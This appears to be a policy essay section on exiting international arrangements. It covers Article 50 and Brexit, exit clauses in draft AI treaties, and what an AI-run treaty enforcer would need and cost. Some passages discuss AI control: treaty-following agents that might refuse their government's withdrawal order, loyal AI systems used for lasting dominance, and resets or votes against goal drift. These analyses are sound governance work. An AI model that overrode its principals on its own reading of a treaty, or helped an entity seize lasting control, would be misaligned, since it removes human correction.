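Under Article 50(3), Union law stops applying to the departing state when the withdrawal agreement takes effect or, if there is no agreement, two years after the notice. The European Council can extend the two years only by unanimous vote and with the departing state's agreement. The legal study *Withdrawal from the European Union* concludes that a state therefore has no right to leave immediately. The other members can't hold it past the deadline, because the treaties stop applying to it even without an agreement.

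Under the fourth paragraph, the departing state's representatives take no part in the other members' discussions and votes on its withdrawal. A qualified majority in these votes is at least 72 per cent of the remaining states, with at least 65 per cent of their population. The departing state remains a full member in all other business until it leaves. Under the fifth paragraph, a state that wants to return must apply like any other country, and every member must agree.

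According to CMS's *Brexit (4): the Article 50 process*, a law firm's guide, the Article 50 procedure would suit a state that wanted no new relationship with the Union. Most states would want one. EPRS's *Article 50 TEU* (2016), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, points out that rights under European law, including those of citizens living in other member states, would end on departure unless an agreement preserved them. The departing state has two years to negotiate such an agreement. The other members would also lose something without one, but usually less, so the deadline strengthens their bargaining position.

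### The *Wightman* ruling

Article 50 does not specify whether a state can revoke its notice to leave. A group of politicians, including Andy Wightman, a member of the Scottish Parliament, took the question to the Scottish courts, which referred it to the Court of Justice in 2018. The British government called the question hypothetical because it did not intend to stay. The Council and the Commission argued that a state could revoke its notice only if the European Council agreed unanimously. Otherwise, they feared, a government unhappy with the negotiations could withdraw its notice, give a new one and gain another two years to negotiate.

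The European Court of Justice ruled on 10 December 2018 that a state may revoke its notice to leave without the agreement of the other members (Brick Court Chambers, *ECJ confirms that Article 50 is unilaterally revocable by the United Kingdom*, 2018). The ruling came less than three months after the Scottish court had decided to refer the question, a speed that Garner's *The ECJ Confirms that Article 50 Notification can be Unilaterally Revoked* (2018) called extraordinary. Kirk's *Case C-621/18 Wightman v Secretary of State for Exiting the European Union* stresses that the Court reasoned from sovereignty, holding that states are free to join and to leave, and that requiring the others' consent for a change of mind would interfere with that freedom.

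The Court of Justice of the European Union set conditions for revoking a withdrawal notice. The state must decide through a democratic process that follows its constitution. The revocation must be unequivocal and unconditional, and the European Council must receive it in writing before a withdrawal agreement takes effect or, without one, before the two years and any extension run out. The state then remains a member on the same terms as before. The Court required the decision to be unconditional to guard against tactical use, though it would be hard to prove that a government was secretly planning to give notice again.

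### Brexit, 2016 to 2020

On 23 June 2016 British voters chose to leave the European Union by 51.9 to 48.1 per cent. The referendum was advisory (Tobler and Beglinger, 2017, *The Development of European Integration*). Prime Minister Theresa May gave notice on 29 March 2017, which set the departure for 29 March 2019. Negotiators agreed on terms in November 2018, but the House of Commons rejected them three times. The European Council extended the deadline three times, finally to 31 January 2020. By then Boris Johnson had replaced May, renegotiated part of the agreement and won an election, and the United Kingdom left on that date. It followed nearly all Union law, without a vote on it, during a transition that ended on 31 December 2020, four and a half years after the referendum.

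The Union used the bargaining power that Article 50 gave it. It refused to negotiate before the notice arrived, then insisted on settling citizens' rights, the money the United Kingdom owed and the Irish border before it would discuss trade. The British government accepted this order and agreed to a financial settlement that it estimated at £35 to £39 billion. Any one of the other twenty-seven governments could have refused an extension, and in April 2019 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held out for a shorter one than most of them wanted. But a refusal would only have made the United Kingdom leave sooner, unless it had revoked its notice, because Article 50 gives the other members no veto over departure.

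The Union also had no physical means of stopping a departure. The customs officers, judges and police who applied European law in the United Kingdom all worked for the British state. When the transition ended, they applied British law because Parliament had told them to. Parliament had already copied most European rules into national law so that businesses would not face sudden gaps in regulation.

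The British government found it harder to take back work that its own officials had stopped doing. It had to recruit trade negotiators because the Commission had negotiated Britain's trade agreements since 1973. It postponed border controls on European food several times, and physical checks began only in April 2024. A member that uses the euro would also have to introduce a new currency. The British case therefore shows what exit is like for a state that has kept most of its own administration. The United Kingdom could leave largely because the Union had worked through British officials, which supports the argument from dependence.

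### What leaving cost

The fullest recent estimate of the economic cost is *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, which Nicholas Bloom and four other economists published in November 2025. They concluded that by 2025 Brexit had reduced the United Kingdom's GDP by 6 to 8 per cent, investment by 12 to 18 per cent, and employment and productivity by 3 to 4 per cent each.

They compared the British economy since 2016 with a weighted average of similar countries, chosen to approximate how it would have grown without Brexit. They also used the Decision Maker Panel, a large survey of British firms, to compare firms that depended heavily on the European Union before the referendum with firms that did not. The country comparison can include the effects of other shocks that hit the United Kingdom unusually hard, such as the pandemic and the rise in gas prices. The firm comparison avoids much of this problem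 but misses any damage that affected all firms equally, such as a general loss of confidence. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, the agreement between their results is some reassurance, though the same economists ran both.

The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official British forecaster, uses a smaller figure. It assumes that the new trading relationship will eventually leave productivity 4 per cent lower than if Britain had stayed in the EU, with imports and exports about 15 per cent lower. The productivity figure, which it was still using in 2025, is an average of outside studies that modelled the effects of higher trade barriers, rather than a measurement of the loss. It covers the effects of the final trading terms, whereas Bloom and his colleagues also count the effects of the transition, including years in which firms didn't know what the terms would be and managers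 spent time preparing for several possibilities.

Some of the cost therefore came from the way the United Kingdom left. The treaties set a deadline and a procedure but left nearly all the terms to negotiation, and a clause that fixed those terms in advance might have reduced the cost. Even so, the country could bear a cost of 8 per cent. It was large enough to make other governments more cautious about leaving, and many British voters now regret the decision, but hospitals and power stations kept running throughout.

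### Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland left the European Union less completely than the rest of the United Kingdom. It has a land border with Ireland, which is still a member. After the 1998 Good Friday Agreement ended three decades of violence, the border became almost invisible, and the British and Irish governments wanted to keep it that way. But once the United Kingdom left the customs union and single market, the EU needed somewhere to check goods coming in.

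The withdrawal agreement moved the checks to the Irish Sea. Northern Ireland went on applying the Union's rules on goods and customs, and the Court of Justice kept the final say on their meaning. Northern Ireland's voters elect nobody to the European Parliament, and no British minister sits in the Council. Northern Ireland had voted to remain, by 56 to 44 per cent, but many unionists, who want it to stay in the United Kingdom, resented a trade border inside their own country. The largest unionist party kept the regional government from functioning for two years.

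In 2023 the United Kingdom and the Union agreed the Windsor Framework, which reduced checks on goods that stay in Northern Ireland. It also lets thirty members of the regional assembly, from at least two parties, ask the British government to block a new or amended European goods rule. When unionists first tried this, over the labelling of chemicals, the government decided that the conditions had not been met. The assembly also votes periodically on whether to keep the arrangements, and in December 2024 it voted 48 to 36 to keep them for four more years.

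Northern Ireland complicated Brexit because both sides wanted to preserve a physical connection, the open land border with Ireland. Parties to an AI-enforced agreement might build many such connections, for example a shared system that balances their electricity grids. A country could then formally leave the agreement and still have to follow its rules wherever the systems joined, with less say over those rules than before.

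### Opinion in the other member states

No other country has given notice to leave the EU since Britain's 2016 vote, though some politicians expected others to follow. In the European Social Survey, the share of respondents who said they would vote to leave in a referendum fell between 2016–17 and 2020–22 from about 29 to 15 per cent in Finland, 23 to 14 in the Netherlands and 24 to 16 in France. It also fell in every other member state with data for both periods. Several parties that had campaigned to leave, including Marine Le Pen's in France, dropped the demand.

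Brexit was probably one of several causes. By the time of the later surveys, the Union had also bought vaccines jointly and borrowed money for a pandemic recovery fund. The political scientist Stefanie Walter analysed surveys from the other twenty-seven states during the negotiations and found that Brexit could encourage support for leaving as well as discourage it. People who thought Brexit was going well for the British were more willing to consider leaving the Union. If the British economy had boomed, the Union might have lost more members.

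### Finke on ending a limit on AI

The most detailed exit terms for AI agreements come from draft treaties that would limit AI itself, which governments would mostly enforce by ordinary means. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a treaty that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. In this scenario, the NATO countries and China have signed, a few less advanced countries have not, and no signatory can switch off another's computers. A state that broke the treaty would mainly lose its reputation for keeping promises.

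Finke surveyed nine treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover a state that wants to leave early. The usual arms control clause lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The notice required ranges from three months, under the Biological Weapons Convention, to two years, under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires a year's notice, and a state at war stays bound until the war ends.

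States have seldom used these withdrawal clauses, with mixed results. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, having reversed an earlier notice of withdrawal, and many governments still don't accept that its exit was valid. Japan's notice under the Washington Naval Treaty ended the limits on warships for all its parties.

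An AI treaty without an exit clause would fall under the same Vienna Convention rules that left it unclear whether a member could leave the European Communities. Article 62 of the convention offers one more ground for leaving, a fundamental change of circumstances. The change must have been unforeseen, affect circumstances that were an essential basis of the parties' consent, and radically transform their remaining obligations. Finke thinks the most likely case is a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But negotiators would also discuss this case the most, so a member would struggle to argue that nobody had foreseen it.

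Finke compares several ways a limit could end by four standards: whether the condition tracks the real risk from AI, whether everyone can tell when it has been met, how much freedom it leaves to states, and whether it has worked before. A fixed term is easy to verify but has little to do with the risk, and AI companies could use its last months to prepare to race. A panel of experts could track the risk better, but governments might not accept its judgement. The parties could wait until a certain time had passed without a serious AI accident, but someone who wanted the limit to continue might then cause one. They could lift the limit once a joint international AI project existed, but any state whose participation was essential could then keep the limit in force by staying out. Or they could agree to write the conditions later, as governments did for the ozone layer by signing a general convention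 in 1985 and binding limits in 1987.

The recommended treaty would run for five years while a new organisation drew up conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier, on four months' notice, because of extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long. If an outsider started building one, a member could give notice and be free of the cap before the outsider's computers were running. About seven in ten of the 86 international agreements that other researchers examined required longer notice.

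The short notice period also helps a member that wants to win the race itself. That member could prepare quietly, give notice, and leave the others four months to respond. Finke accepts the clause only because outsiders might catch up, and would recommend no right of withdrawal if no outsider could do so.

One of Finke's reasons for preserving some freedom is that a state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. If an AI system could reliably prevent cheating, this reason would carry less weight, and the drafters would have less need of an exit clause. But governments deciding whether to join would want one more, because they could no longer count on quietly falling short of their obligations. European governments didn't have to think about this in 1957, when they joined without an exit clause but each kept the officials it would have needed to leave.

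### A withdrawal clause that keeps the ban

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a stricter treaty that would stop the development of AI far more capable than people, perhaps for decades, and would have no end date. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that such AI would probably kill everyone.

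A party could withdraw with twelve months' notice under the usual clause about extraordinary events. During that year it would have to help the others confirm that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. It would hand over its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors (about half a million dollars' worth in 2025), or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, the state would still face what the draft calls Protective Actions if credible evidence suggested that it was trying to build superintelligence. These include sabotage by hacking, the seizure of chips and military strikes, and the remaining parties would agree not to retaliate against whoever carried them out.

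The state could therefore end its membership without escaping the ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond any they found in earlier treaties. They defend the terms by citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. If superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, a treaty that let a state leave with its chips would achieve little. The defence depends on that premise, and governments that doubt it would still have to give up their AI industry to leave.

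The draft is also hard to change from inside. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, could amend it by consensus, and the other parties could only make recommendations. The council would also review Protective Actions after they were taken, but since it decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Any member of the European Union can block a treaty change, but a smaller country in this agreement could not block an amendment, and it would lose nearly all its computing power if it left.

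### Arrangements that expire or must be renegotiated

A time limit ends an agreement without any state having to ask, but it may not return any power to the states. The 1951 coal and steel treaty expired in July 2002, at the end of its fifty-year term. Governments did not regain control of their steel industries, because they had already agreed to bring coal and steel under the general treaties.

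Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice, and that people would design its permanent institutions better after more thought, with AI to help them. It proposes that the founders adopt an explicitly temporary arrangement, with a limit that would force the parties to renegotiate. The model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

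The United States and its allies set up Intelsat in 1964 under interim agreements, as MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) recount in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. The Americans had 60.1 per cent of the votes and in return promised to negotiate permanent terms later. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40 per cent, ended an American company's management of the system, and made it easier for groups of countries to launch their own satellites.

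The promise held under favourable conditions. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans were willing to wait. The United States also needed other countries to build ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that the United States might be less willing to make such a trade over AGI if it expected its lead to grow.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty that follows this pattern. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and permanent arrangements would be due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. Amendments would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any amendment. The draft has no withdrawal clause and no penalty for missing the deadline. If the talks failed, the interim terms might continue,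 and the party they favoured would have little reason to hurry. The founding members would share access to kill switches for the project's data centres. That shared access might do more than the deadline to keep the strongest party negotiating.

### One country leaves four arrangements

If voters elect a government that has promised to take their country out of an international commitment, how hard it is to leave depends on the commitment.

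A government that wants to leave the European Union obtains whatever approval its constitution requires and notifies the European Council. Only its own parliament, courts or voters can stop it at this stage. The other members can refuse to offer good terms or extra time. After two years the treaties stop applying to the country, and its customs officers and judges begin to apply national law. Until then, the government can change its mind without asking anyone.

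Now suppose that the country has signed an ordinary arms treaty with a six-month exit clause, like the ABM Treaty. To leave, the government declares that extraordinary events have jeopardised the country's supreme interests, and it alone judges whether they have. The United States gave notice under the ABM Treaty in December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June despite Russia's objection. The government then has to order foreign inspectors to leave and its factories to start work. No other party can veto the exit, though others may impose sanctions, rearm or, in the worst case, attack.

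In the third case, the country has promised not to attack its rivals' electricity grids and runs its cyber forces with treaty-following agents. The government gives the same notice, but after six months its agents also have to stop treating the treaty as binding. An official would normally take the government's word that the country had left, but an agent might examine whether the extraordinary events had really occurred, or wait for the treaty's tribunal to decide. If the agents conclude that the withdrawal is invalid, they will keep refusing to attack the grids.

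The government's technicians could then retrain or replace the agents, if the state controls its own models. If the parties have locked the certified models against changes, whoever holds the certificates must also act, and can block the exit by doing nothing. The government could still switch the agents off and rely on people, if it has kept enough staff. The drafters could avoid most of these problems by requiring agents to accept a government's written notice as conclusive. Rivals who feared a sudden exit might resist this rule, but without it the right to withdraw would depend on how the agents interpret the treaty.

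In the last case, the parties have built a joint enforcer and given it weapons. When a government gives notice that it is leaving, nothing changes unless the enforcer stops applying the rules to that country. If the agreement has no exit clause, all the other parties would have to consent, as under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, and then instruct the enforcer, so any one of them could block the exit. If there is an exit clause, the enforcer has to recognise that the country has met the clause's conditions. The country's own officials can't end the enforcement themselves, because they never carried it out. Even after a successful exit, the country might be poorly armed compared with an enforcer that still served all the other parties.

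The parties might also hesitate to include an exit clause because it could bring back the commitment problem that the enforcer was meant to solve. In the earlier example of the disputed province, country A could expect six billion euros from attacking now, and at most 4.7 billion from a deal that the rising country B could break after a year. Suppose an enforcer holds both countries to a deal but lets either leave after a year's notice. B can give notice on the first day and leave a year later, when it is strong, so A attacks now, just as it would without an enforcer.

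The result changes with three years' notice. A could take the whole yield for those years, three billion, leaving seven billion. Once free, B could expect 3.9 billion from a war (70 per cent of the seven, less one billion for the cost of fighting), so it would concede the other 3.1 billion without fighting. A ends up with 6.1 billion, slightly more than it expects from attacking now, and B's 3.9 billion is nearly twice what it could expect from fighting today. A right to leave can therefore coexist with a useful enforcer if the notice is long enough. The minimum in this example is just under three years, longer than Article 50 requires and far longer than Finke's four months. B would also have to trust the enforcer to release it on the agreed day, whereas the British government in 2020 did not depend on anyone in Brussels to switch off an enforcer.

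## Money and force: what the Union lacks and what AI could supply

The Union could not have stopped the United Kingdom from leaving, because it had no officers of its own at British ports and no money to hire any. If the Union is easy to defy because it has little money, an AI enforcer might escape that limit without anyone approving a large budget, since enforcement that needs few people could cost very little.

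### Who must agree to a larger budget

The Union spends about 1 per cent of its members' income. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) expects the US federal government to spend 7.4 trillion dollars in 2026, or 23.3 per cent of GDP. The federal deficit alone, at 5.8 per cent of GDP, is nearly six times the Union's whole budget relative to income. National governments do almost all the public spending in Europe, and Moravcsik, writing in Prospect, put the Union's share at about 2 per cent.

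Congress can raise federal spending by passing a law, and no state government has to consent. The Union, by contrast, caps its spending in each field through a multiannual financial framework, adopted every seven years. The Council must approve the framework unanimously after the Parliament has consented, so in practice the heads of government bargain over it at summits. A separate decision sets the sources of revenue, which are mainly national treasuries, along with customs duties and smaller sources such as a charge on unrecycled plastic. That decision also needs unanimity, and every member state must then ratify it under its own constitution, according to Libnanews' *EU budget*.

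At the start of December 2026 the governments had not agreed on a long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. In July 2025 the Commission had proposed 1.76 trillion euros at 2025 prices, or 1.26 per cent of the members' income, up from around 1.1 per cent in the current period. Part of the increase, 0.11 per cent of income, would only repay the Union's pandemic borrowing, according to the European Parliament's *Next long-term EU budget* (2026). The Parliament's two negotiators wanted 1.38 per cent. Germany and six other countries were demanding deep cuts, while seventeen led by Italy and Romania were defending money for farmers and poorer regions, according to Report's *Boycott of negotiations, deep divisions* (2026).

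Governments rejected a Cypriot draft of the EU budget and then an Irish one. On 21 November António Costa, who chairs the European Council, proposed 1.58 trillion euros, roughly 1.13 per cent of income. The leaders could not agree on that either, and their summit broke up early on 27 November. According to TVN24's *Spór o unijny budżet. Trzy projekty w koszu*, Costa was due to publish a new draft on 11 December, a week before the next summit.

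Even Costa's total would exceed the current framework by a quarter after inflation. National contributions would barely rise, from 0.80 to 0.82 per cent of income, because he wants new sources of revenue. One idea is a 3 per cent levy on large companies' digital turnover, which would fall mostly on American firms, according to The Business Times' *EU leaders’ chair proposes new cuts to EU 2028-2034 budget draft* (2026). Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, doubts that such sources would raise much.

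A single government can keep the budget from growing, but it can't cut off the Union's funding by withholding agreement. If governments don't agree on a new long-term budget framework in time, Article 312 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union extends the spending ceilings from the old framework's final year, although many spending programmes would need new laws to continue.

The Union also employs few people. In 2023 its institutions and agencies had about 51,000 staff, around 30,000 of them in the Commission, according to Court of Auditors figures in Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors warns against risk of excessive use*. The total includes 12,500 people at specialised agencies, many of which did not exist when Moravcsik counted fewer than 30,000 employees. The Union still has only about one employee for every 9,000 inhabitants, and staff pay is about 2 per cent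 of its spending.

### Armed officers and borrowed money

Moravcsik also saw no realistic prospect of a European police force or army. The Union still has neither an army nor a general police force, but it now has some armed officers at Frontex, the border agency founded in 2004 to support national border guards. Since a reform in 2019, Frontex has been building a standing corps that should reach 10,000 officers by 2027, with about 7,000 on loan from national forces and about 3,000 of its own. It issues its own officers uniforms and guns and commands them directly from its Warsaw headquarters, according to CILIP's *Frontex soll mehr Personal und neue Befugnisse erhalten* (2026), an article in a German journal on policing and civil liberties.

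On 27 October 2026 the Commission proposed tripling the corps to 30,000. Frontex would double its own officers to 6,000, keep the 7,000 on loan, and draw the other 17,000 from a new reserve, whose members would keep working as national border guards until a crisis. A quick reaction force could deploy within 24 hours, for a month at most. The agency could also join states in buying equipment that uses AI. The Commission wants to give Frontex 11.8 billion euros for 2028 to 2034, about twice its current allocation, but the Irish government, which was chairing the Council, wanted to limit this to 8.9 billion.

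Parliament and the Council have to approve the plan, and they may weaken it. Before the last reform was adopted in 2019, the Commission proposed letting Frontex deport people from one non-EU country to another. CILIP notes that Parliament negotiated this power out of the law and that the Commission has now proposed it again.

None of this would let the Union use force on a member that refused it. The Commissioner for migration, Magnus Brunner, said the quick reaction force would deploy only if the state under pressure asked for it, according to Infobae's *Bruselas pide que Frontex ayude a expulsiones dentro y fuera* (2026). Under the 2019 law, Frontex officers normally work under the instructions of the host country's border guards and need that country's consent to use force. Under the same law, if a state neglects its border so badly that it endangers the others, the Council can tell it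 to accept help from Frontex. If the state still refuses, the remedy is for its neighbours to bring back passport checks on their borders with it.

The phrase "no force of its own" was accurate when Moravcsik wrote but is now slightly out of date, because Frontex has 3,000 officers. The Union still has no force that it can use against a member's will, and 3,000 officers are very few beside the roughly 250,000 police and gendarmes in France alone.

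The Union has moved faster in borrowing for weapons. In 2025 the Council set up SAFE, a fund that lends member states up to 150 billion euros for defence purchases. The Council acted by qualified majority under an emergency article, without needing the Parliament's consent. Twenty-four members have backed a loan of up to 90 billion euros to Ukraine for 2026 and 2027, with 60 billion for defence, according to Libnanews' *European Council*. In November 2026 the Commission proposed lending Ukraine another 45 billion.

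The Court of Auditors warned that the Union's outstanding debt could pass 900 billion euros by 2027, almost ten times its level before the pandemic, according to a summary on Presseportal. That is more than four times the annual budget, so the 1 per cent figure now understates how much money the Union can raise. But the weapons go to national armies and to Ukraine, and the Union commands none of them.

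### Majone on rules that others pay for

In the 1990s the Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone described the Union as a regulatory state, one that governs mainly by making rules rather than by taxing and spending. A government has to find the money to build hospitals, but when it orders companies to fit safety equipment, it pays only for the officials who write the order, and the companies and their customers pay for the rest. An executive whose budget cannot grow can therefore extend its influence by regulating. Majone used this to explain why the European Community had adopted well over a hundred environmental measures before 1987, when the treaties first gave it an explicit power to do so.

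For example, since 2018 the Union has required every new model of car to carry a device that calls the emergency services after a crash. If the device costs a hundred euros and people in the Union buy ten million new cars a year, carmakers and drivers eventually pay about a billion euros a year for it. The Union's accounts include neither that cost nor the salaries of the national officials who approve the cars.

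Moravcsik borrowed Majone's label in Prospect but drew a more reassuring conclusion. He accepted that a regulatory authority could have great power if it controlled how people applied its rules in detail, but the Union leaves most of that work to national officials.

Both accounts can be true. Majone explains how the Union can impose large costs with a small budget, and Moravcsik explains why it often can't make sure that people bear them. Moravcsik's point applies less where the Commission applies the rules itself, as it does in competition cases. In 2018 the Commission, whose competition department had fewer than a thousand staff, fined Google 4.34 billion euros over its Android phone software. Google could go to court, which reduced the fine slightly in 2022, but it could not rely on a friendly ministry to neglect the case.

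The size of an authority's budget is therefore a poor measure of how easily people can resist it. The Union's dependence on national governments' staff protects its members better than its small budget does, at least against rules. Money matters when the Union can withhold it, as Poland and Hungary found, but in those cases higher spending gave the Commission more leverage. An authority that could write rules as cheaply as the Union does, and also apply them cheaply, would have the power that Moravcsik thought the Union lacked.

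### Wealth, dominance and loyal systems

*AGI and Lock-in* describes how an institution could become that powerful if it already dominated the world's economy and armed forces and wanted to stay dominant. It could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered the people and other AI systems that might oppose it. It would then have the resources to watch any possible rival. It would only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating an institution of similar strength, or settling in space beyond its reach.

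An institution's ability to enforce its rules with AI depends on its wealth. An authority with the European Union's budget would command about a hundredth of its members' income, so the members could easily afford more AI systems than it had. A joint enforcer as strong as the one the paper describes would need most of the world's computing power, or parties that had given up the right to build their own.

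The paper also assumes dominance without explaining how a world of separate armies would become one where a single body has uncontested power. It mentions that most of the world's economic and military powers might agree to set one up. The European budget talks suggest how hard that could be, since after sixteen months governments were still arguing over about a tenth of one per cent of their income. They might pay more readily for protection from attack than for farm subsidies, but so far they have preferred to spend defence money at home.

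Finally, the AI systems would have to stay loyal, and even a well-built system's goals might change as it learned. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests precautions such as regularly resetting systems to a version people had tested, or putting the same question to several systems with different experiences and taking a majority vote. The only added cost would be the extra computing.

If the precautions failed, dominance would not protect the founders. According to the paper, a world that kept building more capable AI without learning to control it could end up ruled by it. An enforcer with little money and no weapons would at least do less damage if it went wrong.

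### What a thousand factories would cost to watch

Cheap monitoring could also help a much weaker enforcer. The two powers that capped their long-range missiles, for example, might have to watch a thousand factories day and night to make sure nobody builds extra engines.

A human officer costs roughly 90,000 euros a year, based on Frontex's plans for 10,000 officers and an annual budget of around 900 million euros, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU border control*. This includes equipment and administration but leaves out some of what national governments pay for the officers they lend, so the true figure is probably higher. If each officer works 1,600 of the year's 8,760 hours, keeping one officer at each of the 1,000 factories at all times takes 5,475 people and costs about 493 million euros a year.

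Now suppose that cameras and software do the watching, that sensors cost 20,000 euros per factory each year, and that the software raises one alarm a week at each factory, which two officers spend a day checking. The checks would take 104,000 days of work a year, or 520 officers working 200 days each. For computing, I assume the price *AGI and Lock-in* used for enough chips to match a human brain in 2022, which was ten dollars an hour, or about nine euros. A camera system probably needs much less computing power.

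| Arrangement | Officers | Cost of officers | Computing | Sensors | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers watch every factory | 5,475 | €493m | – | – | €493m |
| Software watches, officers check alarms | 520 | €47m | €79m | €20m | €146m |
| The same, with computing at a tenth of the price | 520 | €47m | €8m | €20m | €75m |
| No officers, with computing at a tenth of the price | 0 | – | €8m | €20m | €28m |

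Software cuts the bill by 70 per cent even at 2022 prices. Once computing becomes cheap, people account for most of the remaining cost, so even cheaper software would save little. Having three systems vote on each alarm to guard against drift would raise the 75 million to about 90 million.

The result depends much more on the rate of false alarms. If the software raised an alarm every day instead of every week, the powers would need 3,650 officers, and the total cost would be about 430 million euros at 2022 prices, hardly less than without the software. Either government could deliberately cause these extra alarms by having its factories do suspicious but harmless things. Whether monitoring becomes cheap therefore depends partly on how much the two governments want it to work.

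Cutting the officers from 5,475 to 520 also removes most of the people who could ignore a breach or leak news of one. Those who remain have more influence, because nobody else checks the alarms. The last row of the table removes them too, but it assumes machines that can enter a factory, open crates and deal with a hostile manager, which would take something close to AGI.

The table covers only the cost of monitoring. If one power expels the officers and unplugs the cameras, the enforcer will know at once, but it will need other means to make that power stop. The European Union's members spent around 380 billion euros on defence in 2025, about five thousand times the 75 million in the third row. AI could make soldiers cheaper too, but it would do so for both sides. To overpower a large state, an enforcer would still need the kind of wealth the paper assumes, but it would not need that wealth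 just to monitor one.

Cheap monitoring would also weaken a check that European governments use. The Union regularly needs money from them, and they can ask for something in return. At the November summit, Poland objected to giving the Union part of its revenue from carbon permits, and its prime minister, Donald Tusk, said afterwards that the others had agreed to treat Poland separately. If one of the two powers threatened to withhold its half of 75 million euros, it would get nothing, since the other could easily pay the whole bill. The two powers could restore the check by making the system shut down unless both renewed their payments every year. But then either could end the monitoring by not paying, and each would have to plan for the other doing so.

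## Could AI enforcement run without the cooperation of states?

To make one of the two missile powers reconnect its cameras, an AI enforcer would need leverage over that state, such as money, chips or weapons. It would also need computers to run on. Governments control most of these things, and so far none has offered them to an AI system.

### What exists at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no AI-enforced agreement. Such an agreement would matter much less without the United States and China, and so far they have mostly agreed to talk. In May their presidents decided that the two governments should hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The governments held the first session in September during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). That month Scott Bessent, the US Treasury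 secretary, proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

Days later both governments announced further talks and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because President Trump dislikes the term AI, and Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Bessent also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

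After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

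An incident channel falls short of even the lightest form of AI-enforced agreement, in which an AI monitors and governments decide, because it depends on each government choosing to report its own accidents. The understanding about military AI conflicts with the strongest form. If both presidents meant it, an enforcer could not use major force until a person approved, and that person would normally work for a government.

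### What an enforcer needs, and who could withhold it

An enforcer needs at least six things. The table shows who could refuse each one, and how soon the refusal would matter.

| What the enforcer needs | Who could withhold it | How soon a refusal would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The few countries and companies that make advanced chips, and the machines for making them | Months or years, because installed chips keep working |
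| Electricity | The state where the data centre stands | Hours or days, unless the site has its own power plant and fuel |
| Sites | The host state, which could enter or seize them | At once, if nothing guards them |
| Software updates | Whoever holds the keys that authorise an update | Slowly, as faults and new ways of cheating build up |
| Weapons | The states that build, arm and repair them | At once if they never hand them over, later for ammunition and spare parts |
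| Legal authority | The parties, their parliaments and their courts | Slowly, as banks, suppliers and staff refuse to deal with it |

Of the inputs to AI, chips have the most concentrated supply. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. This gives a few governments leverage over everyone else, but they weaken it by using it. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Trump said he will keep limiting chip sales to China and acknowledged that China will then develop its own. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy, and he thought China's own industry was probably many years behind. He has an interest in saying so, since the controls are his government's policy.

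An enforcer could depend less on any one host by running copies in several countries. If ten states each hosted a copy and any one copy could do the work, the enforcer could keep working after one host cut the power. The European Union can't protect itself this way, because Danish officials can't apply its law in France. The enforcer would still need some states, but it could do without the one it was trying to restrain.

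### A treaty that pays out by itself

One way to punish a state without its help is to hold its money in advance. In 2020 the political scientist Bernhard Reinsberg proposed that states do this with smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that move money when set conditions are met. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, so no one government or bank controls it. In *Smart treaties*, Lehmann (2025) worked out how a treaty enforced this way would operate and concluded that it could do much less than Reinsberg hoped.

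Lehmann imagines two countries that have been close to war and want any aggressor to pay its victim. They write the penalty into a smart contract. Each buys cryptocurrency and deposits it in the contract, which can pay out only money it already holds. If one country attacks, someone signals the breach to the contract, which sends the attacker's deposit to the victim. The attacker doesn't have to approve the payment and can't stop it.

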